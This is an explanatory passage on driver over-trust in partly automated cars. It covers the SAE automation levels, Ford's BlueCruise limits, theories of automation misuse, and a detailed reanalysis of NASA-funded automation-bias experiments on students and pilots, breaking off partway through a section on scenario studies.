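# Over-trust in self-driving cars: errors of omission and commission

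## What a driver must do in a partly automated car, and how over-trust is defined

Over-trust in self-driving cars is a driver's belief that the car's automation is more capable or more reliable than it is. It matters most in partly automated cars, which steer and control their own speed while the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over whenever the automation cannot handle a situation. Because this rarely happens, the driver may watch for hours without having to intervene, and then have perhaps a few seconds to respond when the automation fails.

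Psychologists were studying this kind of work in cockpits and control rooms long before anyone sold such a car. In the 1990s, in research for NASA, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described two kinds of error people make when doing it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, and a commission error is following the machine's directions when they are wrong. Writers on car crashes have since adopted both terms. How well the terms suit a car depends on what the car does and what it leaves to the driver.

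### The systems in the car

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot issue rules. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) fully describes how one partly automated car, the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, works.

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has chosen. When the car comes up behind a slower vehicle, the system eases off the throttle or brakes, keeps its distance, and speeds up again once the way is clear. Lane centering steers the car to keep it midway between the painted lines, which a camera at the top of the windscreen detects. Together, the two systems control the car's direction and speed. Engineers call this combination a Level 2 system, or partial automation. Ford's version, BlueCruise, has one mode in which the driver must keep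 a hand on the wheel and a hands-free mode that works only on certain mapped highways.

Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking are for emergencies. The warning system sounds a chime and shows a light on the instrument panel when the sensors detect a hazard ahead. Emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted enough, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. It acts only when radar and camera together give the software high confidence that the object is a real hazard. Mach-E drivers can switch emergency braking off until they next start the car, and BlueCruise will still run.

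In a Ford Mach-E, the driver must watch for stopped vehicles at high speed in the dark, because neither the cruise control nor the emergency braking can be relied on to respond to them. Above 65 mph the cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of emergency braking to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions such as high speed and darkness. Ford warns in the owner's manual that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph threshold, so even a driver who had read every page could be wrong about what the car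 would do.

The last component is the driver monitoring system, which uses a camera, a steering-wheel sensor or both to detect whether the driver is paying attention, and warns the driver when they seem not to be. The Mach-E's camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's gaze and head position. It triggers an alert after the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet. Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or alcohol impairment.

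### The SAE levels

The term "Level 2" comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that people usually call *J3016*. The standard defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver drives. The car may still warn, or brake in an emergency. |
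| 1 | Driver assistance | The car steers or controls speed. The driver does the rest and supervises. |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The car steers and controls speed. The driver watches the road throughout. |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The car does all the driving in certain conditions. A person must take over on request. |
| 4 | High driving automation | The car does all the driving in certain conditions and deals with its own failures. |
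| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, without the restriction to certain conditions. |

Collision warning and emergency braking do not raise a car's automation level, because the levels concern sustained driving. A warning only informs the driver, and emergency braking brakes only momentarily.

To distinguish the levels of automation, SAE International divides driving into subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. A Level 2 system takes over steering and speed, along with a "limited" share of the watching and responding, since it must, for example, detect lane lines to follow a lane. The driver does everything else. Much of the trouble probably starts with that limited share, because a driver whose car has braked smoothly behind two hundred moving vehicles can't tell from that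 whether it will also brake for a parked one.

PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, reproduces SAE's wording for Levels 0 to 2, which says that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering" and that you must constantly supervise. A level describes the role the designers have assigned to the person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. For the same reason, better performance does not make a Level 2 system Level 3 as long as its design depends on someone supervising.

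When a Level 4 car runs with no driver, its passengers may trust it far too much, but they cannot fail to monitor it, because monitoring is not their job. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle that works only within a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. At Level 3, the person need not supervise but has to take over on request, and the car can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 2 driver has no such assurance and has to notice that the automation has failed, possibly without any signal.

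### Why the leftover job is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's short paper on process plant operators, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is still the usual starting point on this subject. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operator then gets whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

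Taking over gets harder because skill fades without practice. An expert who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again, and operators tend to have to take over when something unusual is happening and the work requires more skill than normal. They also need to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding, whereas a driver looking up from a phone has no comparable time to prepare.

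Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950 to argue that nobody, however motivated, can keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. That figure does not carry over neatly to cars, because a road is full of movement, even though the driver rarely needs to act on it. Her remark about enforced attention carries over better: plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Similarly, a driver could keep a hand on the wheel to satisfy a sensor without paying attention to the road.

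Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of an operator's job harder "by taking away the easy parts of his task." She argued that failures that unfold within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Her example was a type of nuclear reactor. Highway crashes unfold about as fast, but her rule doesn't quite amount to an argument against Level 2 cars in general, because it covers failures that give no prior sign, and an attentive driver can often see a stopped car some way off. The argument applies when the driver is inattentive, and Bainbridge gave reasons to expect inattention from anyone whose job is to watch a machine that works.

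In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley used four terms to classify how people interact with automation and what goes wrong. *Use* is switching automation on or off by choice. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, leaving the human role as a by-product.

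False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who forget how rare the real event is. Suppose a real emergency comes up once in every 100,000 times that a car closes on something ahead, and a warning system never misses one but sounds wrongly in one harmless case out of a thousand. The driver will hear about a hundred false alarms for each true one, and may well switch the system off. Ford's 65 mph cut-off spares drivers the phantom braking that would make them give up on the system. But it also leaves a gap that only a watching driver can fill, so guarding against disuse in this way can make misuse more dangerous.

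Of the four terms, people quote *abuse* least, though it may be the most useful for cars. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If so, a driver's misuse of the automation is not enough to show who caused a crash, because the design may have encouraged it.

### Belief and behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes over-trust from over-reliance, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It defines trust as an attitude that rests on a person's beliefs about a machine, and reliance as a behaviour. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, effort, self-confidence and lack of time also play a part.

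Suppose two drivers on the same highway are each reading a phone while the car steers. The first believes the car will stop for anything in its path. The second knows it may not stop for a parked lorry, but has driven this way for a year without anything going wrong. Both are over-relying on the car, but only the first over-trusts it. A clearer owner's manual might change what the first driver does, but it would probably do nothing for the second, who already knows what is in it. A driver can also over-trust the car without over-relying on it, by believing it never fails but still watching the road out of habit or because the camera keeps triggering alerts.

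Over-trust can also be limited to a single function of a car. Lee and See used "specificity" to mean how far a person trusts particular functions of a machine rather than the machine as a whole. A driver who rightly trusts the lane centering on a well-marked road may wrongly assume that the braking is equally good.

Automation complacency is a narrower term than over-reliance. It means monitoring a usually reliable system less than the task requires, as the second driver does. Over-reliance also includes using a system where it was not designed to work. A driver who turns on lane centering on a road with worn-out markings and then monitors it closely is over-relying on it but is not complacent.

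The term "automation bias" comes from the cockpit research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, used it for errors that people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person uses the machine's cue as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Automation bias therefore explains how a decision went wrong, whereas over-reliance only describes what someone did.

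Crash reports do not always make these distinctions. The NTSB defines over-reliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed, and adds that this is sometimes called misuse or automation bias, depending on the situation. This definition is workable for investigators, but a finding of over-reliance alone does not show what the driver believed or whether any automated cue misled them.

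### The two errors, and the kind of machine they assume

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka describes omission errors as those in which someone misses a problem "because an automated aid fails to detect it". Many cars have a small light in the door mirror that comes on when another vehicle is in the blind spot. A driver makes an omission error if the light fails to come on for a motorcycle and the driver takes this as proof that the lane is empty and moves over. Mosier and colleagues' 1996 wording is slightly wider, since it also covers people who fail to act because the aid did not inform them.

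Commission errors happen when people "follow an automated directive or warning" without checking it against the other information they have, or even though that information contradicts it. A driver makes this error by following a navigation instruction to turn into a one-way street despite a no-entry sign. Skitka's group then measured how often people make each type of error in a simulated flight task.

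The terms have since been applied more widely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University, uses crashes in partly automated cars as its example of omission and draws its example of commission from a missile-defence system.

The mirror light and the navigation voice give the driver information or a recommendation, and neither affects the car until the driver acts. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering move the car themselves, so the driver must notice a mistake and correct it while it is happening. Cockpits contain both kinds of machine, and Mosier and colleagues wrote that flight computers "recommend or carry out decisions". Skitka and her colleagues also asked in their title whether automation is a decision aid or a decision maker, but they defined omission and commission errors for the decision aid, which advises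 a person who then acts.

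## The flight-simulator experiment that measured the two errors

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (November 1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a flight-simulator experiment that measured both errors. Skitka described the experiment in more detail as the first study in her report to NASA. The machine was purely a decision aid that displayed messages on a screen and never operated the controls.

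If a pilot overlooks a gauge that has drifted into the danger zone and the computer gives no warning, the computer may have made the pilot less watchful, but people also overlook gauges when they have no computer. To test whether the aid contributed to these omission errors, the experimenters showed the same events to people with and without one and compared how many each group missed.

### The task

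Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, one at a time, in a cubicle with a computer and a joystick. The software came from NASA's Ames Research Center and simulated the tracking and monitoring involved in flying an airliner. It divided the screen into quarters.

In the top right quarter of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and took most of the student's steady attention. At the lower right, a pink square moved across a map past red and blue triangles. When it reached a triangle, the student pressed the button for that color, as if radioing the aircraft's position to the ground. At the lower left were four gauges whose pointers moved all the time but seldom left the normal range. If one pointer entered its red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge. If three did so together,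 the student pressed a single reset button instead. If the student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauges returned to normal and the student had missed the event.

Only the top left quarter differed between the groups. For half the students, it held an "automated monitoring aid", which announced events and recommended responses. The other half got no messages and had to spot events themselves.

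After two five-minute practice runs with feedback, each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes each. Together, the flights contained 100 events: 56 with a single gauge, 22 with three gauges and 22 on the map. On average, an event came up about every 40 seconds for just over an hour.

The aid handled 88 of these events correctly. For six it gave no message, and a student who then did nothing made an omission error. For the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. For example, it might tell the student to press a different button when three red gauges meant the reset was needed. A student who followed the directive made a commission error.

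The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right. In a questionnaire afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. So when the aid and a gauge disagreed, the students could see both on the screen and knew which to believe. Drivers rarely have such a reliable check. When a car is not slowing for a dark shape ahead, for example, the driver has no instrument that is guaranteed to be right.

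### What the students missed and what they followed

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Both groups had the same gauges, map and joystick task, so hard-to-see events or workload alone can't explain the aided students' misses. The unaided students probably had to keep scanning because they had no messages to rely on, so they usually noticed these six events along with the rest. The aided students could wait for a message because the aid announced nearly every event.

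Skitka's figures for this comparison imply 64 students, whereas those for her other comparisons imply 79, and she doesn't explain why. The difference between the groups is so large that the missing students would be unlikely to reverse it.

The aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, or about 65 percent. The other group has no comparable figure because it received no directives. These errors were widespread among the aided students. Skitka's percentages correspond to 39 students, of whom nine followed all six wrong directives, nine followed five, and only one followed none.

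In the discussion and abstract of the NASA report, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65 percent, compared with 97 percent for the unaided students. But 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59 percent. The published article confirms the lower figure. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine account of the article that includes an interview with Skitka, gives 41 percent as the share of unannounced events missed and 65 percent as the share of false prompts followed. The NASA report seems to have mistakenly given the commission rate as the accuracy on unannounced events.

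Students who had the aid did better on the 88 events it handled correctly, with 83.03 correct responses against 71.85 for students without it. They also did better over all 100 events, scoring 88.67 against 83.68. If the aid freed some of their attention, it didn't measurably improve their joystick tracking. They rated the session just as difficult as the other students did and reported just as much effort.

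### How much a missed failure has to cost

An aid that raises the total score may not be worthwhile, because the total counts every event equally. We can use Skitka's averages to work out what the students gained and lost with the aid. She did not publish the breakdown below or the calculations based on it; they are simple arithmetic on her figures.

| Events | With the aid | Without it | Difference |
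|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

For the students with the aid, 83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08 equals the 88.67 that Skitka reports. For the students without it, the sum matches her total (to within a hundredth) only if she gave them credit for all six events on which the aid misled the others.

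So with the aid, the students got about 11.2 more ordinary events right and about 6.2 fewer right where the aid failed. If all errors are equally bad, this was a net gain of five events. But if an error on a failure event is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one (11.18 ÷ 6.18), the students would have been better off without the aid.

That threshold depends on generous scoring. For unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as a success, even of the wrong button, because it showed the student had noticed something. Ordinary events required the right response. This is probably part of why unaided students scored 97 percent on the six unannounced events and only 82 percent on the ordinary ones. Crediting them with all six misdirected events is fair if they should have done nothing, but less fair if the event was real and they might have missed it. At their ordinary rate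 of 82 percent, they would have got 4.9 of the six, and the threshold would rise from 1.8 to about 2.2. The conclusion holds either way, because in most jobs where people worry about automation, a missed failure does far more than twice the harm of an everyday slip.

Doing only what the aid recommended would have scored 88, so the students' supervision added about two-thirds of a point to their total of 88.67. On average, they responded correctly to 5.64 of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but got wrong 4.97 of the events on which it was right.

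Failures that matter are much rarer in driving than in the simulator, which favours the automation, but they do much more harm, which counts against it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a general method for weighing these factors, combining the probability that something goes wrong, the rates at which the person and the machine miss problems or raise false alarms, and the harm or benefit of each outcome. The method was meant for choosing whether a human or a machine should detect failures, but the same reasoning applies to a person who has a machine's help.

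In the simulator the aid raised success on each ordinary event by 0.127 (11.18 ÷ 88) and lowered it on each failure event by 0.515 (6.18 ÷ 12). Let *f* be the share of events on which the aid fails, and let an error on one of those cost *c* times as much as an ordinary error. The aid does net harm when

0.515 × *f* × *c* > 0.127 × (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 12 percent, as in the experiment, *c* has to exceed 1.8. If the aid failed on only one event in a thousand, *c* would have to exceed about 250.

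This assumes that people would stay as watchful as the students were even if failures became a hundred times rarer, which is hard to believe. If people stopped checking altogether, they would miss every unannounced event and follow every wrong directive, and the threshold would fall to about 130. That is the lowest it can be for an aid as useful as this one.

For cars, these numbers only illustrate the trade-off, since nobody has measured the same quantities for a driver on a highway. An ordinary error might be a slightly late lane correction that causes no harm. Missing an automation failure is often harmless too, and the calculation has to use the average harm across all missed failures, including the harmless ones. But some of those failures end in a collision with a stopped car at 70 mph. Whether a driver is safer with the automation on therefore depends on how bad the rare failures are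 and how often the driver catches them, and a record of smooth driving between failures contains very little information about either.

### Relying on the aid without overrating it

After the flights, the students estimated how often the aid had failed. On average, they thought that it had announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its directives had been right. The true figure was 94 percent for both. Three of the 40 described the aid as completely reliable but then estimated its failure rates at above zero.

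On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, but they still missed two in five of the events that it didn't announce. People can evidently over-rely on an aid without overestimating its reliability. Similarly, a driver may read a phone despite knowing that the car may not stop.

Two things weaken this reading somewhat. First, the students estimated the aid's accuracy at the end, after they had noticed several of its mistakes, and they may have rated it higher during the flights. They had heard at the outset that it was fallible, though, so they never had grounds for complete confidence. Second, students could underrate the aid and still think it was as accurate as they were. The unaided students got 82 percent of ordinary events right, almost exactly the accuracy that the aided students attributed to the aid. Relying on such an aid might seem reasonable to someone busy with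 a joystick who had to choose between the aid and their own checks, but the students could use both, and a glance at a gauge would have settled any doubt.

Skitka also looked at which students made the most errors. The more strongly students agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, the more errors of both kinds they tended to make. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Students who believed more strongly that the aid had made their responses more accurate also tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. How hard students felt they had tried had no clear relationship with their errors.

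The figures for handing over responsibility fit an explanation that Skitka and her colleagues took from social psychology. People tend to put in less effort and feel less responsible for the result when they share a job with others, and sharing the monitoring with a computer may have the same effect. According to Aviation Today, the team offered two other explanations: most people take the path of least mental effort, and people tend to treat a computer as an authority.

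The correlations don't show which of these explanations is right, and with 39 students they are imprecise. The questionnaire also came after the flights, so a student who had noticed how much they were relying on the aid might have ticked the box about responsibility for that reason. The belief that the aid improved accuracy was largely true, since the aided students outscored the unaided by 11 on ordinary events, so holding that belief doesn't prove over-trust.

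In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but she writes that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest. Estimates of how often the aid missed events correlated with omission errors at −0.32 and with commission errors at −0.28. For estimates of how often it gave wrong directives, the correlations were −0.35 and −0.44, respectively. The slip seems to come from the sentence introducing the measure, where she calls it perceived reliability but defines it as the percentage of failures. The table is almost certainly right, and it also fits her other finding that errors were more common among students who believed the aid improved their accuracy.

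Read this way, the table suggests that belief played a larger part than the averages imply. The group as a whole underrated the aid, but those who underrated it least made the most errors. This negative correlation between reported failures and errors could mean that trust in the aid led to errors, but it could equally mean that students who monitored the gauges less noticed fewer of the aid's failures. A student who watched the gauges would catch more failures and so report more, while one who never looked would not know how many events the aid had failed to announce.

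*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways a person might come to follow a wrong cue. In what the paper calls weak automation bias, the person never looks at the evidence against the cue. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. The paper compares the weak form to complacency and attributes the strong form to excessive trust.

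In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, a student who followed a wrong directive and pressed the wrong button may have ignored the gauge, or seen it and believed the aid. The gauges were always visible, but the researchers counted button presses without recording where anyone looked, so the results don't show which happened.

Later experimenters got around this by tracking which readings participants checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which most readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. They describe two earlier studies from Manzey's group, using much the same task, in which an aid misdiagnosed a fault. In one study 21 percent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 percent did.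 Most of those who followed it had not checked properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything necessary followed it.

That suggests inattention is the main cause, with trust playing a smaller role. But trust may also be why a person skips the check. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that some people weigh the contrary evidence and discount it, while others call up the right reading and fail to take it in. A driver can do the same with a parked car in plain view.

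### From the students to drivers

One objection to the experiment is that the students had no reason to care. They had ten minutes of practice, took part for course credit, and suffered no harm when they missed a gauge, whereas drivers have their lives at stake. The size of automation bias does seem to depend on such things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, concludes that it varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But the bias is not limited to students in the 1990s. The survey also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

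A second difference is that the students had to work a joystick, which kept their hands and eyes busy, whereas a driver in a partly automated car is relieved of that kind of work. Having nothing to do but watch may not make people watch better. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in medical tasks such as reading scans even when people had no second task. A driver with less to do may also use a phone, which the students could not easily do in their cubicle.

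The aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes. For small failures, this rate is closer to that of real cars than it may seem. The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) drove cars with steering and speed assistance through heavy traffic for about 16 hours each, and recorded a notable event an average of every 9.1 minutes. Drivers had to intervene in 85 percent of these events. Most often, the car had responded inadequately to another vehicle cutting in ahead.

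Like the students, a commuter in such traffic gets regular reminders that the car can make mistakes. But those reminders involve vehicles cutting in at modest speeds, not stationary vehicles on a dark highway, and a driver who mostly uses the system on quiet roads may go months without one.

Manzey and colleagues report that participants who had never seen the aid fail were more prone to accept its diagnosis unchecked. If drivers are like that, frequent failures probably made the students more watchful than someone who has driven for a year without incident, and the 41 percent could be too low for the highway. But the students had nothing at stake, which makes the figure more likely to be too high. Nobody can tell from this experiment which effect is larger, so the 41 percent shouldn't be used as an estimate for cars. Drivers do seem likely, as the students did, to look less for trouble when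 a machine is also monitoring for it, even after being told that the machine will miss some of it.

The 65 percent for wrong directives is harder still to apply, because lane centering gives the driver no directive to obey or refuse.

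## Follow-up experiments on pilots, two-person crews and a car with a warning computer

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested professional pilots too, because students with ten minutes of practice might well follow a wrong message that a professional would question. They also tried to get people to check the machine by making them accountable for their performance, giving them a partner, ordering them to verify its messages, and teaching them about errors of omission and commission. Skitka then used written scenarios, one set in a car, to find out why people follow a machine that is wrong.

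### Pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. According to Aviation Today, the route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400.

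To test for the commission error, the experimenters programmed the plane's alerting system to announce an engine fire when there was none. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

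So the pilots held the right belief about the message and acted against it. Similarly, the students had underrated their aid and still relied on it. The questionnaire therefore gives little sign of over-trust.

When the pilots explained their decision, they recalled several other indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it occurred in the 1998 study and in a 2001 study of pilots working in crews. Pilots with such memories can sincerely believe that they followed the rule.

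A pilot could form such a memory in at least two ways. They might glance at the engine readings and see what the message had led them to expect, or they might act on the message alone and fill in the rest when someone asks for an explanation. Mosier leans towards the first explanation and suggests that experience can make the problem worse, because experienced pilots have stronger expectations. The pilots' recollections can't show which happened, but they are a reason to be cautious about crash interviews, since a driver who remembers checking the road may not have checked it.

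Aviation Today suggests that pilots who have not been following events closely may also obey the message because they assume they have missed something, and doubt themselves before they doubt the computer. That would be a fairly sensible inference for someone who knows they have been inattentive, but it would make one lapse of attention lead to another error.

Every pilot in the false fire alarm test received the message, so the result can't show how many would have shut down an engine without it. The magazine reports a partial comparison from a separate study, in which 25 percent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with equipment that sensed the fault automatically. That study is very probably the 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, on which Skitka later modelled one of her scenarios.

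Some cockpit errors fit neither category. Mosier cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight controls were in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate into a mountain. The automation had carried out an instruction that the crew did not know they had given; it had not missed a fault or recommended anything. The displays for the two modes looked much alike. A driver who believes that lane centering is on when it has switched off is in a similar position.

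### Making people accountable

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues also tested whether pilots would check the automation more if they were made accountable for how they used it. This had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But Mosier and colleagues then found that some pilots felt accountable anyway, and that they double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The 1996 abstract by Mosier and colleagues reported the same association among students as well as commercial pilots.

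There is only weak evidence that a sense of responsibility protects people from automation bias, because the researchers looked for the pattern among the pilots only after the experiment and had not assigned any of them to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Alternatively, pilots who remember checking a lot may report feeling accountable for that reason.

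The finding that imposed accountability had no effect on pilots is also hard to apply to drivers. Professional pilots are already accountable for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's extra demand may have added little. Drivers are supervised less to begin with. Still, a dashboard notice that the driver remains responsible is a much milder demand than the experimenter's, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to work better.

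### A second person, an order and a prompt

If one person misses an event, a second person watching the same screen might catch it. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew four flights with the same software as in the first experiment. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

In each pair, one student was the pilot, who worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, helped monitor the gauges and the map while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems. The arithmetic stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

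On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Just over half of them missed at least one event, and almost 80 percent followed two or more wrong directives. Pairs did no better than students working alone on either measure.

The second crew member must have helped much less than an independent watcher would. Skitka observed an average miss rate of 31 percent across the two groups. If crew members had watched independently, that average would mean that students working alone missed about 43 percent of the unannounced events and two-person crews missed about 19 percent (0.43 × 0.43). A gap that large would have been hard to overlook with 48 crews of each kind.

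The co-pilot's arithmetic probably explains part of this. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared job, may explain another part. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If a computer already does most of the monitoring, each member of a pair can leave the job to the other person or to the computer.

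Skitka also varied the instructions. The experimenters told one group of students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must check every directive. The third group got the same order as the second, along with an explanation of the two errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

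The prompt made no difference to either type of error. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, but commission errors varied with the instructions. Students who had been told about the two types of error followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.31 for those who had only been told to check and 3.84 for those with normal training. The last figure is close to the 3.92 in the original experiment.

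Sources differ on which type of error the training reduced. A 1998 conference abstract from the group reports fewer omission errors among students. But the reduction was in commission errors according to both the NASA report, which gives the averages, and the abstract of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 journal article on the crew study. These two accounts are later and fuller, so commission is almost certainly correct.

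The effect of the training is less certain than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reports an *F* value of 12.80, which is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. A value that high would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each of the three groups had 32 crews, her averages and standard deviations give an *F* of about 3.8. The variation between groups, before the division, is 12.6, so she may have reported that figure instead of *F*.

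An *F* of 3.8 still suggests that training about the errors works better than normal training. The estimated benefit is 1.25 fewer commission errors out of six, with a plausible range from about 0.3 to 2.2. Skitka also concludes that this training was more effective than simply ordering people to check, but the recalculated figures do not support that, because a difference of 0.72 errors between two groups of this size could easily arise by chance. The order alone may also have helped a little, since the group that received it fell between the other two.

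Even if the benefit is real, the best-trained students still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives minutes after hearing about this mistake. Professional crews may be harder to help. In *Air Crews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tried similar training and prompts on two-person airline crews in a simulator and found that neither had an effect.

Training could reduce errors of commission but not errors of omission because a directive gives people an occasion to check. Someone who has learned that directives can be wrong knows to look at the gauges when the next one appears. An unannounced event gives no such occasion, so people can catch it only by watching everything all the time, which the aid had seemed to make unnecessary. The "Verify" prompt did arrive at the right moment, but it came with every directive, right or wrong, so the students couldn't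 learn from it which ones to doubt.

For a driver, a failure the car doesn't warn about matters more than a wrong message, because being sceptical of the car's messages doesn't help someone who is waiting for one.

### Did people fail to look, or look and disbelieve?

Omission errors in the simulator were fairly clearly failures of vigilance. The button presses had not shown whether students who made commission errors had skipped the gauges, which Skitka calls "short-circuited analysis", or had read them and believed the computer anyway, which she calls "discounting".

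She tried to separate the two explanations by removing the need to check the gauges. She gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them what each indicated and how often each was right. If the students still preferred the computer, they must be discounting the gauges. If the preference disappeared, the errors in the simulator had more likely come from a failure to check.

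The car version had 69 participants. They imagined driving home late in the evening on a highway through the city, in a luxury car they had just bought. The car had an on-board computer that monitored the oil pressure, engine temperature and fuel, as well as ordinary gauges for the same things.

For one group, a computerised voice kept repeating that the engine was overheating because there was no oil pressure, and recommended turning the engine off immediately to avoid permanent damage. The temperature and oil pressure gauges both read normal. Skitka reversed this for the other group. The gauges showed a high temperature and a problem with the oil pressure, but the computer found nothing wrong, even after the driver pressed a button to make it check again.

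Skitka confirmed that the students had understood the conflict, then asked each of them to choose 18 times between pulling over and driving home. The computer and the gauges were each right 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time, giving nine combinations. (In places Skitka gives the highest value as 99 percent.) Each combination came up once in a safe, familiar neighbourhood and once in an unsafe, unfamiliar one.

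A choice that agreed with the computer scored +1 and a choice that agreed with the gauges scored –1. Because the computer and the gauges were equally reliable over the whole set, a student with no preference would average about zero. The actual average was –0.01. Given the spread of the scores, the true average could plausibly be between about –0.13 and +0.11, which means that students like these would agree with the computer in 43 to 56 percent of choices. A small preference for the computer is still possible, but the rate would be well below the 65 percent of wrong directives that students had followed in the simulator.

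### The preference for action

The students tended to favour whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated that they should stop the car. This held in eight of the nine combinations of reliability. The exception was an unreliable computer paired with highly reliable gauges, where students followed the gauges regardless of what they showed.

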